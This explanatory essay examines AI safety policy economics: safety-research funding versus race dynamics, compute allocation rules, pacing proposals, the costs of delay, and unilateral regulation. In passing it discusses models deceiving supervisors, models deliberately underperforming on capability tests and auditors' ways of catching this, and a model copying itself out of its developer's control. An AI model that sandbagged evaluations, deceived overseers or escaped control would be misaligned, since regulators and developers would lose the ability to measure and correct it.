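A regulator could ban its staff from joining a developer for a year after they leave. They would then have less reason to please a future employer, but good candidates might refuse the job if it meant a year out of work in a fast-moving field. Paying former staff during that year would help. If ten of the 50 specialists left annually and each received $300,000, this would cost $3 million a year.

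## Does safety funding work without rules on speed?

Funding safety research can make AI less dangerous even if nothing limits how fast companies develop it, but a company that expects less danger has less reason to wait. In Gan's race model, developers respond to better safety research by moving faster, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit. Economists have debated a similar effect on the roads since 1975, when Sam Peltzman argued that safer cars had led Americans to drive less carefully. Most later studies found that seat belts saved lives anyway.

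### Why better research can speed up the race

In the model, waiting helps a developer because safety researchers use the time to learn. More productive research removes more of the danger in advance, which leaves less for another month's wait to remove. A developer that was undecided between waiting and moving faster will therefore move faster.

| What researchers learn each month | Risk of catastrophe if developers kept their old speed | Compute that racing developers put into capability research | Risk of catastrophe in the race |
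|---|---|---|---|
| 25% less than the baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% more | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% more | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as much | 32% | 95% | 44% |

If researchers learned 25% more each month and nobody changed speed, the risk would fall by 12 percentage points. But developers race faster in response, which adds back 3 points, about 26% of the reduction. The faster race cancels 34% of the reduction when learning rises by half and 29% when it doubles. The share is lower at double the learning partly because developers run out of compute to move into capability research.

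Developers also race harder when safety research is less productive, because they learn so little by waiting. Improving the research from the first row to the baseline would cut capability research's share of compute from 95% to 50%. So safety funding could slow a race or speed it up, depending on how productive the research already is. Nobody has measured that, and Gan's baseline relies on a guess.

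### Safety work and speed limits together

Gan also raised the share of compute that every developer puts into safety, with and without a common rule on speed. The table gives the risk of catastrophe in each case. The middle column is for a rule that may delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months. The 16% in that column follows from the paper's formulas but does not appear in the paper.

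| Compute for safety | Developers race | Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | Common rule, no limit on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 47% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | About 16% | 4.1% |

More safety work reduces the risk by 21 percentage points even in a race, but it would help more if developers didn't speed up. With 25% of compute in safety, they put all the rest into capability research. If they kept to their old speed, the risk would be about 46% by the same formulas, so the speedup again cancels about a quarter of the gain.

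The developers in Gan's model also leave no compute for customers, because the model leaves out what they earn from customers during the takeoff period. A real company needs that income, so it would probably speed up less. Gan also had to hold the safety share fixed, because developers with no income to protect would otherwise move all of their customers' compute into safety.

The common rule with no limit on delay achieves far more than the extra safety compute, mainly because it gives researchers more time. The takeoff period lasts 69 months under that rule, compared with about 16 months in the race with a 25% safety share. In those 16 months, researchers learn what would take them 26 months at the baseline rate. The 5.8% therefore reflects both regulation and the safety research that developers do during the 69 months.

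The comparison also depends on how Gan assumes people learn. Researchers learn twice as much in twice the time, but with five times as much compute they learn only 62% more each month, because half of the learning needs no compute of its own and the other half grows with the square root of compute. If safety research made better use of compute, funding would compare much better with delay.

Adding safety compute to the unlimited rule reduces the risk by less than two percentage points, because nearly halting capability research already removes most of the danger. The combination matters much more under the more realistic one-year rule, where either measure alone leaves a risk of about 50% and both together leave about 16%. The rule stops developers from using safety gains to move faster, and the extra compute lets researchers learn more in each additional month the rule provides.

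A 25% safety share would itself need a rule, because governments could hardly afford to buy the extra safety work. Anthropic has $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. If it spread them evenly over two decades, it would spend about $45 billion a year. Raising its safety share from 5% to 25% would then take another $9 billion of compute a year, about a hundred times the annual budget of Britain's AISI.

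### Cheaper compute for developers

Governments could instead make compute cheaper and hope that developers use some of the savings for safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives a condition for this to work. When identical developers compete, cheaper compute makes AI safer if

α > θβ

and more dangerous if α is less than θβ. Here α is the percentage by which the odds of avoiding a disaster improve when a developer uses 1% more compute for safety. β is the percentage by which performance improves when it uses 1% more compute for that. θ is the percentage by which the odds worsen when performance rises by 1%.

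Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster doubles its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 83%. If θ is 2, meaning that better performance makes safety much harder, the chance falls to about 74%. A general subsidy could therefore raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how hard it will be to make more capable models safe.

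Subsidizing only one developer works if the subsidy is so large that no rival can compete, but a modest subsidy can make matters worse. The paper tests a modest subsidy that halves one developer's price. If better performance makes safety somewhat harder, it is safest to help the developer that is already better at raising performance, because its larger lead lets it spend more on safety. If better performance makes safety much harder, it is safest to help nobody.

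Subsidizing the more careful developer can also backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. According to the paper, the subsidy reliably helps only when the careful company believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival believes, and when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The economists checked these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, which is weaker than a proof.

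The model doesn't include a subsidy for safety compute alone, which would be hard to confine to safety in practice. If a developer uses 5% of its compute for safety and the government gives it enough chips to add another 5%, the developer can move its own 5% into capability research and do no more safety work than before. To prevent this, the government could require the developer to keep using its own 5% for safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* suggests studying contracts of this kind, in which a developer gets cheaper compute in return for committing to a level of safety.

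### Ordinary accidents

The travel agencies in Tsoy's model pay for some safety training without being told to, because a chatbot's mistakes damage their reputations. A fine for each accident would give them the same kind of incentive by making accidents more expensive.

Public money could displace some of this private spending. In the model, safety training by the chatbot's provider and training by the agency are partial substitutes. Suppose an agency wants the protection that 1,000 of its own training examples would give, and a government pays the provider for training equivalent to 300 of them. The agency could then collect 700 examples instead of 1,000, and the chatbot would be no safer.

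A minimum safety standard would prevent this if auditors could check that companies met it. Tsoy finds that a minimum for either the provider or the agencies increases investment in safety. A strict standard also reduces profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Funding could complement regulation here if a subsidy covered part of the cost of meeting the standard.

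Economists disagree about whether weak standards help. In a model by Laufer and colleagues, which Tsoy discusses, weak regulation can reduce safety. Tsoy finds no such effect after adding competition between the agencies and bargaining over fees. Neither result is much evidence about catastrophes, which Tsoy's model excludes. A company may not survive its first catastrophe to learn from it the way it can learn from complaints about bad advice.

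### Who should give up the computing power?

Extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares these two sources for a single regulated developer. The regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe but limits how much service customers lose and how long any advance is delayed.

Taking compute for safety research from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay better models. If the compute comes from capability research instead, current service is unaffected and safety researchers have more time before each advance. In Gan's main comparison, a unit of safety compute cuts 25% more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up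 when it finishes.

Whether the compute should come from customers alone or also from capability research depends on the share of all compute that customers would get after the takeoff period. If that share is more than about 63.5%, customers alone should give up compute now, because a delay would deprive them of a lot of future service. If it is lower, they lose less from delay, and capability research should contribute too. In the baseline, customers get 45% during the takeoff period. They could get up to 95% afterwards if data centers built for training can also serve them.

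The threshold rises as the regulator demands more safety work, because each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last. If the regulator allows customers to lose about a third of their service during the takeoff period, taking resources for safety work from capability research does less harm than taking them from customers, however many chips customers could use later.

The answer also changes if capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, because slowing it then causes less delay. Gan estimates from Anthropic's figures that paying customers account for at most 27–38% of its compute spending. At 27%, capability research could be above 64%, which would make it the source of compute that causes less delay, but at 38% it would be below.

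Gan then calculates how much risk a regulator could remove if customers lost 11.5% of their service, equal to about two months of average service. At a constant rate, that is enough to raise the safety share from 5% to almost 15%. Doing more of the safety work early is better, because the knowledge then protects every later stage and customers value compute more once models have improved. With this timing, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if AI is less dangerous to begin with. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

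These gains don't require slower development, but they do require a limit on speed, which the regulator sets by holding capability research at or below half of compute. In a race, developers with a 25% safety share would still face a 53.6% risk, slightly more than the regulated developer faces with much less safety compute. A rule that only stopped companies from accelerating could therefore preserve most of the benefit of safety funding, and it would probably meet less resistance than a slowdown.

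### Two proposals that combine research with limits

The AI Futures Project published four options in August 2026. It would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty, but would choose between the second and the third.

| Option | Limit on development | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. | Desirable, but hard to include because officials can't easily tell it from capability research |
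| Minimum shares of compute | For example, 70% serves customers and 25% goes to safety, leaving 5% for capability research. | 25%, with the results published |
| Older models for research | Companies may use AI in their research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. | A minimum share is optional |
| Limit on risk | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the law caps it, for example at 1% a month. | Each company decides what it needs to stay under the cap |

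The second option combines the two policies most directly. Its main drawback is that a fixed share gains most of the extra time early, when models are less capable, but extra time is more valuable later. The group prefers the limit on risk if officials can make it work, because it would let a company move quickly when that was safe. But the risk estimates would be subjective, so companies could press assessors for a lower figure, and a hostile government could use a high one to punish a company.

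A limit on risk would also change what safety research achieves. Suppose a discovery halves the danger at any given speed. Under the risk limit, a company could accelerate until its risk was back at 1% a month, so the discovery would increase speed without reducing the monthly risk unless the government lowered the cap. Under fixed shares of compute, the company couldn't accelerate, so the risk would fall. But the risk limit would give companies a stronger commercial reason to pay for safety research, because the research would allow them to go faster.

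Dario Amodei's proposal depends even more on what researchers do with the time a slowdown gives them. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful AI from the weaker models of the day. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

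On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside each company, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, linked the announcement to the coming change of power in Congress. Under Amodei's proposal, states could mostly go further than the federal law, and a company that followed that law could still be liable for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both conditions but thinks even Anthropic's safety standard is far too low.

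Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. The leader does have the most to gain from a rule that keeps everyone in their current positions. That is a good reason for Congress to write the limits instead of Anthropic, but it doesn't show that limits are a mistake.

Anthropic isn't alone in asking for government involvement. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also says that no single company should decide the pace. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

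### Telling safety research from capability research

A company that must use 25% of its compute for safety has a reason to call other work safety research, and much research does serve both safety and other goals. Auditors could count the chips fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to judge an experiment's purpose.

The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to make models more capable would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its rivals. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published everything, and would seldom have to decide what each experiment was for.

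But researchers often need to test safety methods on a company's best models, and publishing all the code could reveal how those models work. The company might then use older models for its safety research, which would make the results less relevant. The AI Futures Project would exempt some code from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors approve other exceptions. It suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies misuse all of it, and raising it to 25% once the rule works.

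Published research can still speed up development. The group assumes that the 25% would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research. This would shorten the takeoff period from about 33 months to 28, according to the timing formula in Gan's race model. The rule would still extend takeoff beyond the 18-month baseline, but by about 10 months instead of 15.

The minimum for customers has loopholes too. A developer could sell model access to another firm, have that firm use it to produce training data, and buy the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what their customers do. Auditors inside the companies would check compliance, with help from whistleblowers.

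Voluntary promises of compute are even harder to rely on. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but no outside auditor checked whether it kept the pledge. The next year Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that much.

### What rules need from researchers

A government can't enforce a limit on capability or risk until someone finds a good way to measure it. The measure must also work when companies try to cheat, for example by training a model to do badly on tests on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, to see whether hidden abilities appear, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of cheating. Governments will probably have to pay to develop these methods, as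 with other independent tests.

Even a well-designed rule may achieve little if the regulator has no money. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that one federal proposal would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but would let companies release them anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. Companies would then benefit whenever CAISI was short of staff. Unclear terms also weaken rules. The institute notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyberattacks, officials still hadn't settled on a definition of the incidents it covered.

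Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, take this as a reason to first build up the government's ability to regulate, and to avoid heavy rules until the need is clear. Their approach does little harm if the danger turns out to be small. It also makes later rules better, because officials will know more about the technology. But companies keep racing in the meantime, and laws take time to come into force, as with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait.

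Rules can also make research more useful by creating demand for it. At present a company can ignore a published method for detecting deception. If the law required the company to show that its current model wasn't deceiving its supervisors before training a more capable one, it would want the best available method and might pay for a better one. Companies would still have little reason to fund work that might take ten years to help. The AI Futures Project admits that its limit on risk has this problem, because the limit rewards companies for keeping near-term risk low. Long-term research would still need public grants.

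Governments can try rules before the measurement research is finished. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with trials, especially of a requirement that companies use 5–20% of their compute for published safety research. A trial would fund useful work immediately and show how often auditors and companies disagree about what has to be published.

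## How much delay is worth its cost?

Delaying a powerful AI model is worthwhile if the model might do serious, lasting harm and people can use the extra time to make that harm less likely. Otherwise the delay mostly postpones benefits. In economists' models, the best policy ranges from launching at once to phasing AI in over almost 60 years, partly because the models are based on different assumptions about what people learn by waiting.

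A regulator can err by allowing something harmful or by blocking something useful, and how cautious it should be depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. In the earlier invented example of 200 models, the regulator's tests failed 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and passed 2 dangerous models and 171 safe ones. Refusing the models that failed is right if releasing a dangerous model is at least 2.4 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Refusing even the models that passed would be right only if it were at least about 86 times as bad. Somebody who fears extinction would put the ratio far above 86, and somebody who worries mainly about bad chatbot advice might put it below 2.4, so they could disagree about which models to release even if they agreed on every test result.

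Officials tend to notice the harm from approving a bad product more than the harm from blocking a good one. People hurt by an approved product complain, but a patient whom a blocked product would have cured usually never finds out. Developers have the opposite bias, since they profit from a release.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

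When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's. A year at today's consumption is worth 6. Consuming ten times as much raises that only to 6.9, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

Jones adds up these values over all future years, giving later years less weight. The total is about 325 without AI and 342 with it. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by 342 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise the total to only 350 and the acceptable risk to only 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the total would be 458 and the acceptable risk 29%.

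| Risk aversion (γ) | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because they don't lose value the way extra income does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different model and also finds that people should tolerate very little risk when γ is above 1, however fast the economy grows. So with a γ of 2 or more, faster growth alone wouldn't justify the 5–10% risk that AI researchers typically estimate, but large medical advances might.

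These thresholds apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while AI becomes safer, but leaves this out of the model. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause. Its original code contained an error, and the version corrected in August 2025 recommends pausing in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

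### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. If the harm appears, some industries won't be able to go back to the old technology. Every year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so the economy should start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

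In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful. If it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology by then cannot stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times what an industry produces. Under these assumptions, the best time to take to adopt the technology everywhere is about 40 years if it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

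Surprisingly, a better technology should take longer to spread. By the paper's formula, the first industries should adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous industries should wait longer because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Waiting also sacrifices less in the long run when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

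Private companies would adopt the technology too early because they don't pay for all of the damage it causes. A separate tax for each industry could correct this, but it would require detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler "regulatory sandbox" can also help, in which low-risk industries may use the technology freely while high-risk ones must wait until a set date.

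In this model, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. If harms show up only when people use AI, delaying its use also delays discovering them.

Suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and causes damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful. With nothing to learn, it would be worth using only if the chance of harm was below 25%. Now suppose that using it everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and that people can stop if it is. If the chance of harm is 40%, they lose 0.6 on average in the first period and gain 0.6 in the second, so they break even. Using AI to learn about it is therefore worthwhile at any risk up to 40%. (Gans's January 2024 draft gives a formula with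 a higher limit, apparently because of a sign error.)

The answer changes if people can't stop using AI. Assume that the chance of discovering the harm is proportional to use, with a 50% chance at half scale. At a 20% risk, the regulator should allow about two thirds of full use in the first period. At 28%, it should allow a little over 40% of full use, even though it would allow none if use revealed nothing about the harm. Above about 29%, it should allow none.

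Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. A laboratory test may miss these because they depend on how millions of people respond. Schools, for example, can't learn how chatbots affect students' motivation without letting some students use them. But releasing an AI that might escape human control is a poor way to learn whether it will, because the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe. For that danger, tests before release are much more useful, and the case for waiting is stronger.

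### The danger of standing still

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might eventually prevent many of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The analysis counts only the interests of people alive today.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

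If launch can be delayed for safety research, the best delay depends on how fast that research reduces the risk. A person with 40 years left to live has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so when the launch risk is 20%, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by at least about 2 percentage points. The table gives the best delays from the simplest version of the timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

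| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

These percentages are relative, so a 20% risk that falls 10% a year is 18% after one year. Waiting is often pointless if research is very slow, and doesn't need to be long if research is very fast.

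Some results of Bostrom's model are fragile. If people care 3% less about each later year, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. Few people would fully accept how the model values lives, since the same arithmetic would make it right to kill 97% of the world's population so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The model also ignores future generations, although extinction would prevent them from existing. In the model, older people generally have more reason than younger ones to want an early launch. But in *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the push to accelerate AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

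In many cases, Bostrom favours pausing late, once the system is finished. Researchers can then study it directly instead of guessing from weaker models, and can use it to help with the research. In one scenario, the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, and 5% a year after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is worth more at later stages. The case for a late pause assumes, though, that developers can contain the finished system while they study it.

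Halting technological progress could also be dangerous for humanity as a whole. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that it would leave people exposed indefinitely to risky technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. Faster progress may bring protective technology sooner, and it makes people richer, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The paper finds that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Growth can still be too fast, because doing many risky experiments at once may be more dangerous than doing them one after another.

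This argument supports a long delay or none, depending on how large the other extinction risks are. Suppose launching a powerful AI today carries a 5% risk of extinction, safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and a successful launch would end all other extinction risks. If those other risks add up to 0.1% a year, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it waits about 16 years. If they add up to 1% a year, it should launch immediately. Nobody knows the true figures, and it is far from certain that AI would remove the other risks.

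### What caution has cost in medicine

Drug regulators have had to choose between the two kinds of mistake for decades. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, the United States began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman found that new drugs fell from about 41 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and that the net cost amounted to a 5–10% tax on their medicine.

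Later evidence suggests that the law explains only part of the fall. The number of new drugs had been dropping since 1959. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. That would mean American regulation roughly doubled the cost of each new drug, a large effect but much smaller than a before-and-after comparison suggests. Useless drugs were also more common than Peltzman's conclusion implies. When the government reviewed more than 3,400 products that went on sale between 1938 and 1962, it found about 30% of them ineffective.

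A single approval standard can be too strict for one disease and too lenient for another. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat studied the usual standard for drug trials, which allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes. They weighed the harm from approving a bad drug against the harm from rejecting a good one, using data on how much each disease shortens and worsens lives. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, they calculated that the best limit was 24–28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was 1.2–1.5%, stricter than the standard.

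AI rules could vary in the same way. A model that might help a novice make a biological weapon should face a strict test, while a tool that helps doctors find tumours could reasonably face a more lenient one if cancers would be missed without it. But unlike a bad drug, which mostly harms the people who take it, a dangerous AI could harm people who never used it. Regulators also have no record for AI comparable to the thousands of earlier trials they can draw on when judging a drug.

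### What Europe's rules have cost

Nobody can yet measure the full cost of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, because companies don't have to follow them until December 2027 at the earliest. Forecasts have differed widely. In 2021 a study for the European Commission estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used this figure to predict that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that the 17% applied only to companies that followed none of the required practices already, and that most AI systems wouldn't count as high-risk.

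There is better evidence on the GDPR, Europe's privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. This suggests broad rules can discourage small developers, though the study didn't put a value on the extra privacy. A frontier developer could afford the cost of complying much more easily.

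Several AI products have reached Europe later than the United States. Google's Bard chatbot arrived in July 2023, about four months later, and Meta's AI assistant arrived in March 2025, about a year and a half later. The disputes behind these delays were mainly about privacy, so the delays are weak evidence about the AI Act's effects.

Italy provides a more direct test, because its privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many people evidently got around the ban. A rule that is easy to avoid does less economic harm than it seems to, but it also gives users less protection.

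In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. It argued that the technical standards companies were meant to follow were late, and that many countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to guess how to comply, and some would have paid for work that the final standards made useless. The Commission expected its wider package of digital reforms to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Civil rights groups objected that people would be unprotected in the meantime, for example when a company uses AI to reject job applicants.

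Delay can defer large benefits. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast cancer screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. If a rule kept hospitals from using such a system for two years, doctors would find some women's cancers later than they could have. Slowing the development of frontier models wouldn't delay this screening, because the system already exists and doesn't depend on them. It would defer benefits that are possibly much greater but also much less certain.

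### Making mistakes cheaper

Governments can also look for rules that do less damage when they are wrong. One is staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a model would bring the public $1 billion of benefits a month but has a 5% chance of causing $50 billion of damage before anyone withdraws it. Releasing it to everyone has an expected damage of $2.5 billion. Releasing it to 2% of users for a month reduces the expected damage to $50 million and defers a little over $900 million of benefits, so it is clearly better if a month is long enough to reveal the problem.

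In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest, because it feared people would use the model to write fake news. It found no strong evidence of misuse. The caution was probably unnecessary, but it delayed the full release by only a few months. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) likewise recommends small experiments instead of a pause. Such experiments work for harms that grow with the number of users, but they offer little protection against a model that could copy itself out of its developer's control, since a single escape might be enough to cause serious harm.

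Time-limited rules expire unless lawmakers renew them, which limits the damage from a rule that turns out badly and makes lawmakers look at the evidence again. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that early legislation has hidden harms, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture, and favors letting judges adapt existing law case by case. An expiry date reduces these harms without leaving people unprotected until a court has ruled. But temporary laws often outlast their expiry dates. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that were about to expire. A rule can also expire at a bad moment, and a developer that expects a pause to end soon may use it to prepare to accelerate.

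An adaptive speed limit caps how fast a company can scale up a technology, and the regulator raises or lowers the cap as it learns more rather than on a fixed schedule. For example, a law might let a developer double the size of its largest training run once a year, then allow faster growth after a year of good test results or require slower growth after a serious incident.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows that a speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or what it wants. A company that moves quickly may have good evidence that its technology is safe, or it may just be reckless. A tax on speed wouldn't stop a reckless company that was willing to pay, but a cap would. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025), finds that a similar cap on the total amount of the technology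 in use is the only rule with this robustness that a regulator can apply without committing itself in advance. That matters because companies may not believe a promise that a future government would want to break. Because these caps are designed for the worst case, they may be too cautious in ordinary ones.

A government may want to promise to limit both how dangerous AI becomes and how long development is delayed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether it can keep both promises when nobody knows how productive safety research is. The scenario again has an 18-month takeoff period at full speed and a 75% risk of catastrophe. The government caps the monthly hazard at close to 1% and allows each stage of development to arrive at most 12 months late.

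Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they used all of the company's compute, each halving would take about 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. The government can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Otherwise, it would have to accept more danger or a longer delay, whatever rule it chose.

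Gan's main policy, "learn-then-replay", starts with a period in which all compute goes to safety. The company then goes through the same development it would have done at full speed. Because compute doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is roughly 70% as productive as Gan assumes, and even then it reduces the risk from 75% to 8%.

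Customers would bear the loss, with no service for the first two years. They would lose only 13% of the value over five years, because most of the compute arrives later, but few companies could survive two years without sales. If the government had good evidence that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the least costly version of the policy would need only 7.5 months of learning at the start, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value. Measuring how much protection safety research provides could therefore spare companies and customers much of their losses from delay.

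## Can one country regulate while its rivals race?

A country can probably regulate its AI developers without waiting for its rivals, as long as the rules delay them by less than the country's lead. It can also fund research, protect its models from theft and prepare for accidents without slowing anyone down. A delay longer than its lead is much riskier unless its rivals slow down too.

### The case against slowing down alone

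*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as declaring in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Vice President Vance had warned a Paris summit in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That same year, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

If Congress slowed American developers by a year while Chinese developers carried on, Chinese companies could win customers and attract researchers, and China's armed forces could get the best tools for hacking and planning. If a careless Chinese developer then lost control of a powerful model, Americans would suffer from the catastrophe anyway. The United States might also never catch up. In Gan's scenario, the second half of progress to superhuman AI takes only three months, so a country a few months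 behind at that stage would be far behind in capability.

The American lead is short enough to make this a serious worry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were some months behind the best American models. The United States has a much bigger advantage in computing power. It has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel's report described in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

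American law can't stop people elsewhere from downloading a Chinese model. In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published the weights in November. The Next Web reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%. If American officials blocked a model because it was too good at hacking, criminals might get similar abilities from a free model some months later. But software companies could use those months to fix security flaws in their products.

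### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Abiri accepts that AI matters for national security but argues that removing safety rules makes a country less secure. Rivals soon copy any advance, so moving faster gives a country only a short lead. Unregulated models also give adversaries better tools for propaganda and cyberattacks, and eventually for biological weapons. Abiri adds that clear rules can encourage innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability.

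The point about innovation is the least convincing, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, and a speed limit on AI would be meant to slow developers down. Regulating alone is also risky, because a country that slows down could lose its lead within months.

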